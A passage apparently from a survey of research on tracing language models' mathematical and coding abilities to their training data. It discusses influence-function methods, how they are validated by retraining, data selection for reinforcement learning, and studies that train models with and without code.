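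Fine-tuning on the half of the data selected by influence gave a score of 79.8% on GSM8K, compared with 78.0% for a random half. The random half did slightly better than all of LIMO. Selecting examples to help with maths did not preserve the model's other abilities. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fine-tuning on all of LIMO lowered the score from 29.7% to 12.0%. The score was 21.3% with the random half and 16.5% with the influence-based half.

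The influence-based selection did not clearly help another model. Humane and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the 90% of the data chosen with Llama. On GSM8K, every version of the data scored about 96%, which left little room for improvement. On OlympiadBench, the full dataset had the best score, 46.9%, and the influence-based selection scored 46.4%. On AMC 2023, the influence-based and random selections both scored 57.8%, while Mid-PPL scored 61.3%.

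Model size may also limit how far a data selection transfers. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, had larger models write several solutions to each of about 12,000 maths problems. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on either the solutions to which the model being trained assigned the highest probability or those to which it assigned the lowest. After one pass through the data, training on the high-probability solutions gave better results at every size on almost all of ten benchmarks.

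After five passes, the results depended on the model. The 1.5B model scored 57.6% on MATH-500 with the likely solutions and 44.4% with the unlikely ones. The 8B model did better with the unlikely solutions on nine of the ten benchmarks, though often by a small margin. The models also differ in generation and earlier training, so size may not be the only cause. Still, a selection that suits a small model after a short run could be wrong for a larger model that trains longer.

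### Tracing gains from reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on worked solutions uses fixed training text, whereas in reinforcement learning the dataset supplies the problems and the model learns from its own attempts, or rollouts. A problem's influence therefore depends on what the model happens to write and on how each attempt's reward compares with the rewards of other attempts.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) gives a formula for a single training step. If the model makes an attempt y at problem x, the effect on the log-likelihood of a solution y′ to another problem x′ is approximately

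η · A · [∇log p(y | x) · ∇log p(y′ | x′)],

where η is the size of the training step. The advantage, A, is positive if the attempt did better than expected and negative if it did worse. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a successful attempt at one problem makes the solution to the other more likely, and a failed attempt makes it less likely. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the advantage depends on how an attempt's reward compares with the rewards of other attempts at the same problem. A problem that the model always solves, or never solves, has an advantage of zero and no influence at that point in training.

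Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*, estimate how removing a problem would change the final training reward. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, use influence to choose training problems. Their method, CROPI, compares the direction of each problem's gradient with that of a validation set, trains on the 10% of problems that match best, and repeats the selection at each stage. Because generating new attempts took 320 seconds per training step in their set-up, compared with 36 for the gradient computation, they base the comparisons on attempts that the model wrote before training began.

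With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, CROPI needed 2.66 times fewer training steps than training on the full dataset. That figure excludes the computation needed to choose the problems. After 1,000 steps, the average score on GSM8K and MATH was 70.3% with CROPI and 69.4% with the full dataset. When Zhu and colleagues chose problems only once by influence, the score was 68.7%, compared with 69.3% when they chose them by how often the model solved them. The benefit of influence therefore seems to depend on updating the selection as the model changes.

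Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score individual attempts instead of problems. They compare each attempt's gradient with that of good worked solutions, drop attempts with negative scores, and give more weight to those with high scores. Across five models, this raised exact-match accuracy on GSM8K by 5.7 to 12.6 points over PPO, the standard algorithm they modified. When they took the most common of several answers, the gain was only 1.7 to 4.2 points. The standard errors are mostly around one point, but they come from five runs of each trained model, so they may not reflect how much results would vary if training were repeated.

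Better training results do not prove that the scores identify which attempts taught the model something. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether they do by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, some attempts received an extra reward for this answer. These attempts were the known cause of the behaviour, so an attribution method should rank them highest.

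About 9% of the attempts had received the extra reward. Gradient-based methods aimed at the behaviour had a hit rate of 38% to 42%, about the same as the 39% to 42% achieved by ranking training steps by gradient size alone. The extra reward had made the rewards for the same prompt differ, and in GRPO such differences produce large gradients whatever the model is learning. Among the steps in which the model had learned anything, no method did noticeably better than chance. Scores for single attempts also changed between training runs, and even when Nautiyal generated new attempts with the same model.

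This small study used a nonsense word, and maths problems may behave differently. But gradient size could affect maths studies in the same way, because attempts at a problem that the model solves about half the time also receive different rewards. Zhu and colleagues remove the effect of size by comparing only the directions of gradients, while Shu and colleagues use the plain product of the gradients, which gives more weight to attempts with large gradients.

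Some of the gains from reinforcement learning may depend little on the particular training problems. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, compared 18 training runs on two small base models, most of them by other research groups with different data and algorithms. One run used meaningless rewards, and a few used a single training example. Runs on the same base model still largely agreed on which difficult test problems became easier, while the correlation between the two base models was only 0.25. For one base model, Duan also measured how similar each test problem's wording was to that of the training problems, and found almost no relation to the improvement (a correlation of 0.04).

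Part of what improves therefore seems to depend on the base model rather than on the training problems. The base model's success rate on each problem before training does not fully explain this, since its correlations with the improvement were only 0.19 and 0.29. The best predictors available before training, which included a larger model's success rate, explained at most 30% of the predictable variation. The training problems may still matter, since similar wording is a poor test of whether two problems need the same method. In a single run, the pattern common to all runs explained only 28% to 36% of the differences between problems, and measurement noise explained another 5% to 7%. The rest was specific to the run, and some of it could come from the training data.

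### When practice in one subject harms the other

Training on one subject and testing on the other gives more direct evidence about cross-subject effects than gradient scores do. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,000 coding problems. Both improved at coding, but on the maths benchmark MATH-500, the base model fell from 56.4% to 50.8%, while the instruction-trained model rose from 69.0% to 72.0%.

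The researchers attribute the base model's decline to the rigid form of the coding data. The model became less flexible in how it presented its answers, and the grading program could not always find them. In a separate test, the instruction-trained model was trained on logic puzzles and then scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with the prompt format used in training, but 1.8% with another format. A drop of five or six points could therefore easily come from formatting, with no loss of mathematical ability.

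Maths training had a similarly mixed effect on coding. Training the base model on DeepScaleR, a collection of maths problems, raised its HumanEval score from 70.1% to 82.0% but lowered its MBPP score from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both benchmarks test the ability to write short Python programs, so a general loss of programming ability probably doesn't explain the drop. When Li, Pan and colleagues trained the base model on maths and code together, it did about as well in each subject as when trained on that subject alone. It averaged 47.2% on maths and 75.1% on coding, compared with 47.5% after maths alone and 74.0% after code alone.

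*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports no such conflict. Every version of reinforcement learning it tested, including one that used general chat prompts, improved all the maths and coding scores by similar amounts. MATH-500 scores rose from 71.6% to 77.6–81.0%, and MBPP scores from 44.1% to 56.1–62.2%. Most of the gain on MATH-500 came from fewer reasoning errors. The starting model had put a correct solution in the wrong format only 1.8% of the time, so formatting was less able to distort the comparison.

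Two other studies found that maths training helps coding more than coding training helps maths. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), a small model learned to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on maths also improved its choices for code, while training on code brought small and unstable gains for maths. The researchers point out that faulty programs can pass a limited set of tests, which makes the reward for code less reliable. In *ROSS* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B trained again on attempts from its own earlier reinforcement learning. Training on maths attempts improved all the coding scores in the study, whereas training on code attempts lowered the AIME 2025 score by 1.8 points and raised the AIME 2026 score by 1.6.

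## Testing influence scores by retraining

An influence score predicts how a model would differ if it had been trained on different data. Testing that prediction requires training such a model, or many like it, and measuring the difference. Kou and colleagues and Humane and colleagues used their scores to choose new training data and then looked for better benchmark results, but results can also improve because of new problems in the data or luck. A stricter test is to predict the effect of removing particular training data, retrain without it, and compare each prediction with the result.

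### Removing data and measuring the change

Removing one example usually changes a model too little to measure, so the standard test removes many at once.

1. Score every training example for one query.
2. Draw a number of random subsets, M, each containing perhaps 1% of the examples.
3. Predict the effect of removing each subset by adding up the scores of its examples.
4. Retrain once without each subset, and measure the loss on the query.
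5. Rank the subsets by predicted change and by measured change, and correlate the two rankings.

The result is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). If no two subsets tie, it equals

LDS = 1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / (M(M² − 1)),

where dⱼ is the difference between the predicted and measured ranks of subset j. Suppose four subsets have predicted ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and measured ranks 1, 3, 2, 4. The differences are 0, −1, 1 and 0, their squares add up to 2, and the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A score of 1 means that the two orders agree completely, and random guessing gives 0 on average. Researchers repeat the calculation for several queries and report the mean or median.

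Four subsets are far too few for a reliable test. Of the 24 possible orders, 4 give an LDS of at least 0.8, so a random order would score that high one time in six. Random orders have an average LDS of zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.30 for 12 subsets and 0.15 for 48.

The LDS would be the same if every predicted effect were ten times too large. A high LDS is therefore evidence that one subset matters more than another, but not that removing either subset would raise the loss by a particular amount. The score also depends on how much data the researchers remove. Lee and colleagues note that even MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training process, has a lower LDS when the removed subsets are larger, because its linear estimate is accurate only when the training set is close to the full dataset.

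### Variation between training runs

Two runs on identical data produce different models if they start from different random parameters or read the examples in a different order. A retrained model can therefore differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the missing data. *MAGIC* splits the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

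Here f̂ is the predicted loss, f is the loss after one retraining, and E[f] is the average of f over many retrainings on the same data. A better attribution method can reduce the first part but not the second, which is the variation between runs.

This variation limits how well any method can do. If the true effects of the removals vary as much as the runs do, even a perfect prediction of the average effect correlates at only about 0.71 with single retrainings. If the runs vary ten times as much as the effects, the correlation is about 0.10. Retraining several times for each subset and averaging raises this limit but takes several times the compute.

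*MAGIC* instead repeats one run exactly, so that only the removal can change the result. This makes very small effects measurable. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, the measured effects of removing 1% of the data had a standard deviation of 0.0003 on a loss of 0.34. Ordinary variation between runs would presumably hide effects this small.

But a prediction tested this way applies only to that run. Lee and colleagues point out that *A Bayesian Approach to Analysing Training Data Attribution in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) had already described how scores for single examples vary between runs.

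### Checks on fine-tuning data

Ruis and colleagues tested whether EK-FAC influence scores identify examples that affect accuracy. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere's older Command series on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test whose questions can require addition, subtraction or counting. They scored the examples for their influence on 50 validation questions, removed those with the highest scores, and fine-tuned the original model again, five times for each setting. For comparison, they removed the same number of examples chosen at random or by TracIn, which here is the plain gradient product. They repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples from RACE, a multiple-choice reading test.

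| Examples removed | Accuracy, random removal | Accuracy, removal by TracIn | Accuracy, removal by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, 500 of 8,000 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| DROP, 1,000 of 8,000 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| DROP, 2,000 of 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE, 1,000 of 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| RACE, 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Removing 2,000 DROP examples chosen by influence left accuracy at 0.38, compared with 0.57 after random removal, a difference of nine or ten questions out of 50. This is good evidence that examples that influence the log-likelihood also affect accuracy, at least in fine-tuning. The advantage over TracIn is less certain. Ruis and colleagues call it significant on DROP for every number of removals except 1,000. But if the ranges they report are standard deviations over the five runs, the difference between influence and TracIn at 2,000 removals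 is only about 1.4 standard errors.

Another test used GPT-2, fine-tuned for three passes over Wikipedia text, and measured perplexity, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. Removing 300 documents chosen by EK-FAC influence scores gave a perplexity of 23.05, compared with 22.45 for documents chosen by TracIn and 22.15 for documents chosen at random. EK-FAC led much more clearly than in the accuracy tests, which used a single pass over the data.

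However, these checks provide little evidence about the pretraining scores. Their setting differs from pretraining in several ways, and Ruis and colleagues call the same experiment on even a subset of pretraining data "incredibly computationally expensive".

- The smallest DROP removal took out the top 6% of the examples, whereas the reading of pretraining documents covered the top 0.01%. A method can pick out a useful 6% and still be wrong about which documents come first.
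- In the fine-tuning tests, the gradients of the questions and the examples came from the same parameters, whereas the pretraining study combined gradients from two versions of the model.
- Fine-tuning lasted one pass over a few thousand examples, all of which the researchers scored. Pretraining is vastly longer, and the researchers scored only a sample.

The accuracy tests also traced short answers rather than worked solutions, so these tests cannot show whether a document that states the slope formula taught the model to calculate slopes.

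Ruis and colleagues add a caution about negative results: if a removal leaves accuracy unchanged, the score may still be right about the likelihood.

### Tests on random subsets of language-model data

EK-FAC does much worse when the test removes random subsets of the training data. *MAGIC* tested this by fine-tuning Gemma-2B, an open model from Google, on instruction data with random 1% subsets removed. The MAGIC method predicted the resulting losses with a correlation of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. On GPT-2, Quirke and colleagues measured a low correlation of 0.26 for EK-FAC.

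These results are consistent with the DROP test. A random 1% contains both helpful and harmful examples, whose effects largely cancel, so the subsets differ little. A method needs accurate scores for many unremarkable examples to rank these subsets, but only roughly correct scores for the most extreme ones to lower accuracy by removing the top quarter. Fixing the random seed also makes the test harder for EK-FAC, because the measured effects then include details of one training run that EK-FAC doesn't capture.

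Studies that read only the highest-ranked documents therefore use EK-FAC where it is most reliable. Adding up the scores of every code document in a corpus also depends on the middle of the ranking, where EK-FAC is least reliable, although averaging over many documents removes some of the error.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results in their own tests partly to uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. If they are right, the same method could do well on one fine-tuned model and badly on another.

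The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) compares attribution methods on the practical tasks of choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and finding the sources of facts. No method was best at every task, and simple methods that do not attempt attribution were sometimes good enough. The results also depended on how the tests were designed, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that a method will work for tracing mathematics.

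### Examples that overlap

The usual test adds up the scores of a subset's examples, which assumes that they act independently. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, estimate how much this assumption matters. Let N be the number of training examples and f the loss on a query. For each example in a group S, multiply its gradient by the inverse curvature, and call the sum of the results u. Removing the group then changes f by approximately

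(1/N) ∇f · u + (1/2N²) u · H_f u,

where H_f is the curvature of f. The first term is the ordinary sum of influence scores. The second is the interaction term, which compares every example in the group with every other. It is usually large when the examples push the parameters in similar directions.

Suppose a model has one parameter, removing a document shifts it by 0.1, and f has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 1. Removing one document then raises the loss by 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.105, so the interaction term hardly matters. Removing ten near-copies shifts the parameter by 1 and raises the loss by 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is 50% more than the sum of their scores. Adding ten near-copies lowers the loss by only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because each new copy lowers it less than the one before.

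Heo and colleagues checked this against retraining on six small tasks, mostly image recognition, using groups of similar examples. The plain sum predicted the effects well on some tasks and barely on others. Adding the interaction term improved the rank correlation on every task, by up to 0.67.

The researchers then used influence scores to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, selecting about 13,500 examples from a pool of 270,000 for each benchmark. The benchmarks included GSM8K and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The results are averages over five runs.

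| How the examples were chosen | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.8% | 24.7% |
| Highest influence scores | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| LESS | 41.8% | 8.8% |
| RDS+ (similar representations) | 58.4% | 24.7% |
| Influence with the interaction term | 52.7% | 30.9% |

Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave a GSM8K result 27 points below random selection. Adding the interaction term, with the same gradients and curvature estimates, raised the result by 33 points, so much of the shortfall probably came from choosing near-duplicates rather than from faulty individual scores. Matching by similarity did better still on GSM8K, and Heo and colleagues suspect this is because the problems are so alike that finding similar examples is enough. LESS scored 8.8% on AQuA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the model probably often failed to answer in the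 required form.

### Learning rate and length of training

Pretraining takes far more steps than any of these fine-tuning runs, and errors in influence scores grow with every step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow an example's effect through the training run. They left one example out of a single update, continued training, and compared the final change in loss with the change the methods predicted.

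Many influence methods assume plain gradient descent, although developers train nearly all modern models with the AdamW optimiser. For GPT-2, replacing the usual formula with AdamW-influence raised the rank correlation between influence scores and retraining results from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate.

The remaining error comes mostly from treating each update as linear. Each step adds a small error, which is larger at higher learning rates, and the errors build up until training ends. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation was 0.28 at the highest of three learning rates and 0.67 at the lowest, which was one twelfth of the highest. In small image classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked examples from the last few steps almost perfectly, even at high learning rates, but did worse on earlier examples.

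Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error that needs no retraining. It had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the real error, though only on networks that recognise handwritten digits. If it also works on language models, researchers could use it to find out which scores to distrust when retraining would take too much compute.

### Influence that changes sign

Even an accurate score for the whole run may not show how an example affected the model at different points in training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small linear network to learn the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats.

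While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the dog example helped it predict the features of a sparrow, since both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, the same example made the sparrow predictions worse. Retraining without the dog example showed the same reversal. The researchers also removed examples for short periods, which did the most damage when their estimated influence was highest.

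Similar reversals appeared in the Pythia language models, for which many intermediate checkpoints are public. Lee, Smith and colleagues estimated influence by varying the parameters slightly around each checkpoint and recording which losses rose and fell together. Early in training, training on opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa. Later it made those predictions worse, as the model learned to tell the two apart. The influence between tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text began to grow after about 128 steps, peaked at around 30,000, and then fell.

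The toy model shows that such reversals can be real effects of the data. The Pythia results rest mainly on estimates and concern the structure of text rather than mathematics, but they point to a problem in tracing any skill that a model learns in stages. If a method adds up influence over the whole training run, helpful effects at one stage can cancel harmful effects at another.

### Arithmetic learned from scratch

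In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues tested influence scores on models that learn arithmetic during pretraining. Half of the training data was web text, and the other half was synthetic arithmetic in four families of equal size. To write "start with 17, multiply by 2, add 6", they used

- worked examples, which state the problem in a fixed layout and then give the results, 34 and 40,
- verbal procedures, which describe the same steps in sentences,
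- code traces, which carry out the steps as assignments to a variable x.

The fourth family, primitive facts, consists of calculations such as 88 × 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418. They use the same operations, but no calculation uses the result of the previous one.

The training data included five sequences of two operations, but never addition followed by multiplication. All 200 test problems required that sequence, for example adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3 to get 156. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them. A model with 86 million parameters solved 189, and one with 152 million solved all 200 after a third of its training.

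The models learned the skill, but only narrowly. On simple problems within the trained number range, they scored up to 99% in familiar notation but at most 2% when the same problems were written in ordinary English.

Lee and colleagues used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens. In a full run of the smaller model, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back through training. Over 30,518 steps, that multiplies it by more than 10⁵², but single-precision numbers only go up to about 3 × 10³⁸. As a result, 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the derivative made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. With 12 subsets per run, the test is too small to show whether the scores are useless or moderately good.

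The researchers then scored much shorter stretches of training. They trained four checkpoints of the larger model for another 100 steps each on new blocks, and scored only those blocks. They retrained from the same checkpoint 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the blocks.

| Checkpoint | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
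| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

The scores were less accurate over longer windows. For the smaller model, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 steps and −0.08 over 400. The windows also used a constant learning rate and batches eight times as large as in the original run, so the validated scores describe short continuations of training rather than the run that produced the model. The scores predict changes in loss, and the number of solved problems rose by at most seven within a window, so they do not explain the later jump in accuracy.

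Looking at the top of a ranking would not have revealed which scores were wrong. The plain gradient product ranked arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, as one might expect, but its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21.

Even the validated rankings of single blocks barely correlated with rankings from runs with other training settings (0.09 at most). Within one window, the rankings for different test problems correlated at 0.08 to 0.42, so changing the settings generally altered the ranking more than changing the problem did. Ruis and colleagues found correlations between slope questions within one model, and a second training run might show the same pattern with different documents at the top.

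### Sensitivity and net benefit

The families behaved consistently across runs, unlike the single blocks. Lee and colleagues used each family's lift among the most helpful and most harmful 5% of blocks to measure local sensitivity, which is how strongly single blocks can move the loss in either direction. To measure net benefit, they deleted the whole family and retrained the model.

For the deletion test, the researchers started from the checkpoint at which the larger model solved 17 problems. They removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks, either all of one arithmetic family or a quarter of the web text, and trained on the rest for eight passes. The results are averages over three runs.

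| Family | Lift, most helpful 5% | Lift, most harmful 5% | Problems solved after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples and primitive facts each made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their proportional share of both tails of the influence scores. When retrained without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after random deletion. From the average scores alone, neither family would have seemed to matter, because the averages were close to zero and changed sign between windows.

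High lift in both tails can therefore accompany a large net benefit, but it does not prove that there is one. The four arithmetic families ranked in the same order by lift and by how many fewer problems the model solved after they were deleted, a match that would happen by chance one time in 24. Code traces were overrepresented in both tails, as code was in the pretraining rankings, but the model solved only nine fewer problems after they were deleted than after random deletion. With three runs, that difference was not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.08).

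A simpler possible explanation for the worked-example result is that the model forgot the test's layout rather than the arithmetic. Worked examples are the only family in that layout, and the model ended up solving fewer problems than the 17 it solved at the start. Testing it in the verbal or code layout as well would help settle this. Primitive facts are better evidence that content matters, because they share neither the test's layout nor its chained steps. Deleting them reduced the number of solved problems by 22 (p = 0.015).

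The apparent gain of 15 problems from deleting web text is also ambiguous. The deletion raised arithmetic's share of the remaining data from 50% to 57%, and that increase could account for the gain.

In a final experiment, Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, neither of which contained any arithmetic. They then gave both models the same 800 steps of maths training. The code-first model solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the web-first model solved 26. A model with no maths phase solved none, so training on code alone had not taught the task.

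In further training with random blocks removed, the code-first model averaged 160.5 and the web-first model 129.5. Each model continued from its own checkpoint just before its accuracy rose, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the advantage was a head start.

Influence scores from the maths phase could not have revealed this advantage, because they covered only blocks from that phase and the code that made the difference came earlier in training. Within the maths phase, the scores predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly for both models, with an LDS above 0.99, but deleting the code traces there did no more harm than deleting random blocks.

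## Training with and without code

Researchers can test whether code makes a model better at maths by training one model with code and one without, then comparing how many maths questions each answers correctly. This ablation measures the net effect of code, which the influence rankings cannot determine because code was overrepresented among both helpful and harmful documents. It also includes the effect of anything the model learned from code early in training, which influence scores computed on the finished model may miss.

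For years, most of the evidence came from comparing finished models. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, recount that in 2022 Fu and Khot speculated that code was partly responsible for the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. But finished models usually differ in much more than the code in their training data. Even comparing Llama 2 with Code Llama doesn't isolate the effect of code, because Code Llama is Llama 2 with further training on code, so it has seen more data in total.

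### Choices that decide the answer

Petty and colleagues varied the amount of code in the training data in two ways, starting from 132 billion tokens of English web text. In one set of runs, they kept the total fixed and replaced a share m of the text with code. In the other, they kept all the text and added code until it made up a share m of the data, for a total of 132/(1 − m) billion tokens. With m at 50%, the first design uses 66 billion tokens each of text and code, and the second uses 132 billion of each. Because the second model trains for twice as long, they also trained one on 264 billion tokens of text alone.

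When the total amount of training data is fixed, the effect of adding code depends on what it replaces. Suppose that a billion tokens of web text add nothing to a maths score, a billion tokens of code add 1 point, and a billion tokens of maths text add 8. Replacing a billion tokens of web text with code then raises the score by 1 point. But if the code replaces a mixture of 80% web text and 20% maths text, the score falls by 0.6 points, because that mixture would have added 1.6. The first ablation would suggest that code helps with maths and the second that it hurts, even though the code itself adds 1 point in both.

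The stage at which code is added also matters. It can be added at the start of pretraining, throughout, near the end or only in fine-tuning, and later training can make up for what an earlier stage lacked. Finally, "code" can mean anything from bare Python functions to web pages, notebooks and forum answers that explain a program in prose.

### The studies that found code helpful

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared a new 2.6-billion-parameter model with two existing models, of 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, that were trained mostly on Chinese text. They trained the new model on about 100 gigabytes of similar text and 50 gigabytes of Python.

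| Test | Text, 2.6B | Text, 13B | Text and code, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.36 | 45.45 | 40.90 |
| Law | 27.00 | 27.00 | 28.70 |
| Science | 45.93 | 45.18 | 46.06 |
| Analogies | 32.24 | 35.52 | 36.12 |
| Questions about code | 47.01 | 46.85 | 50.50 |
| Writing code (MBPP) | 0.52 | 1.34 | 5.06 |

The model trained with code beat the text-only model of the same size on every test. Ma and colleagues conclude that code in pretraining improves reasoning in general, but the differences outside coding are small. All the logic scores are multiples of 1/22, so the test seems to have had 22 questions, and the gain from 36.36 to 40.90 is a single question. The MBPP scores measure how closely a program's text matches a reference solution, not whether the program works.

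The models also differed in more than the code in their training data. Petty and colleagues calculate that the text models trained on about 26.5 billion tokens and the code model on about 42 billion, or 58% more. The models also used different optimiser settings and split text into tokens differently. The comparison did not include a maths test.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on instructions with and without code. Adding code instructions improved the smaller text model's coding scores, but of its other four scores, two rose and two fell. They infer that code should go in pretraining to improve general reasoning, and that in fine-tuning it mainly helps with coding. Their fine-tuning data included MBPP's own training problems, so some improvement on MBPP is unsurprising. The model with code at both stages scored lower than the model with code at neither on science (41.90 against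 44.45) and analogies (27.20 against 30.45). One would expect a general improvement in reasoning from pretraining on code to survive fine-tuning.

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, controlled the amount of data much better. They pretrained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they trained small models on 200 billion tokens each and varied the share of code. Average accuracy on 11 reasoning tests was highest with 25% code, a relative gain of 3.4% over the model trained without code. It stayed about level up to 75% code, then fell to 18.3% below the text-only model when the data was all code. Factual knowledge got worse with every increase in code, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%.

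They also varied the order of the data and trained each small model on about 400 billion tokens. A final stage, the cooldown, added 40 billion tokens of high-quality data.

| Data before the cooldown | Reasoning before cooldown | Reasoning after cooldown | Coding after cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.0 | 54.1 | 4.4 |
| Half code throughout | 51.8 | 53.2 | 8.4 |
| Half code, then 90% text | 53.0 | 54.9 | 5.8 |
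| All code, then 90% text | 53.3 | 52.1 | 7.5 |

The paper's best-known figure, an 8.2% relative improvement in reasoning, is the difference between scores of 49.0 and 53.0 before the cooldown. After the cooldown, the lead shrank from 4.0 points to 0.8, and the other two models with early code fell behind the one that had started with text only. Code made up a fifth of the cooldown data for all four models, so the last two columns compare early code with late code. The 8 billion tokens of code in the cooldown, along with maths and other good data, seem to have made up for most of the disadvantage of starting with 400 billion tokens of text alone. For the model in the third row, a cooldown with code raised reasoning by 3.6%, while one without code did not raise it.

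These results provide little evidence about mathematical ability, because the 11 reasoning tests cover common sense, reading comprehension, elementary science and similar skills. The only maths result is in an appendix, where including code at every stage raised a small model's GSM8K score from 2.9% to 4.12%. Both scores are so low that the models could hardly do the task.

Petty and colleagues did test arithmetic, using models with 374 million parameters and five random seeds for each mixture. When they replaced text with code, accuracy on multiple-choice arithmetic rose until code made up 40% to 50% of the data and then tended to fall. When they added code without removing text, accuracy rose modestly. In both designs, code affected accuracy more for longer numbers.

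The multiple-choice format leaves some doubt about what the models learned. One question asks for 68,824 × 42,716 and offers seven answers, including "banana", "house", a number with two digits too few and one with two digits too many. A model can rule out those four without multiplying, so training on code may have partly taught the models what an answer should look like.

Code also lowered accuracy on questions such as how many legs a horse has, and on turning active sentences into passive ones. Across the multiple-choice tasks in the fixed-total runs, more code significantly widened the spread of effects (p = 0.0002) and improved the tasks that benefited most (p = 0.006), but it did not significantly change the average. Petty and colleagues still call code helpful on balance.

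### A challenge from finer definitions

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that earlier studies credited code with the effect of the explanations around it. They divided a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens into seven kinds of data and drew a line between two that others had combined:

- "Code" consists of standalone programs and functions, mostly from GitHub, without comments or surrounding explanation. More than 60% of what remains must be code.
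- "Code-NL" mixes code with natural language, as in notebooks, question-and-answer pages and tutorials, and often concerns applied problems in mathematics, finance or science.

"Tracing Language Models' Mathematical and Programming Abilities to Their Training Data with Influence Analysis" compares models trained on all the data, on everything except Code, and on everything except maths text. All three mixes included Code-NL. The total number of training tokens was fixed, so the remaining kinds of data replaced whatever was removed, in proportion to their size.

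The researchers report that including pure code lowered the average maths score by 14.38%. Scores fell sharply on hard tests, by 22.64% on MATH and 47.16% on OlympiadBench (a collection of competition problems), but hardly changed on GSM8K. These are relative declines, which look more dramatic than the raw scores. An appendix gives the raw results for four smaller variants. Two are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks ("experts"), and two are ordinary dense models.

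| Test | Model | All data | Without pure code | Without maths text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32 experts | 54.6% | 56.5% | 25.3% |
| GSM8K | 16 experts | 46.4% | 49.7% | 22.3% |
| GSM8K | Dense, 5B | 64.6% | 63.1% | 44.3% |
| GSM8K | Dense, 1B | 27.0% | 29.6% | 11.0% |
| MATH-500 | 32 experts | 26.4% | 33.6% | 7.0% |
| MATH-500 | 16 experts | 24.0% | 27.0% | 8.8% |
| MATH-500 | Dense, 5B | 38.0% | 45.4% | 11.6% |
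| MATH-500 | Dense, 1B | 22.8% | 25.6% | 3.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 32 experts | 10.2% | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 16 experts | 14.2% | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| OlympiadBench | Dense, 5B | 15.6% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| OlympiadBench | Dense, 1B | 4.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

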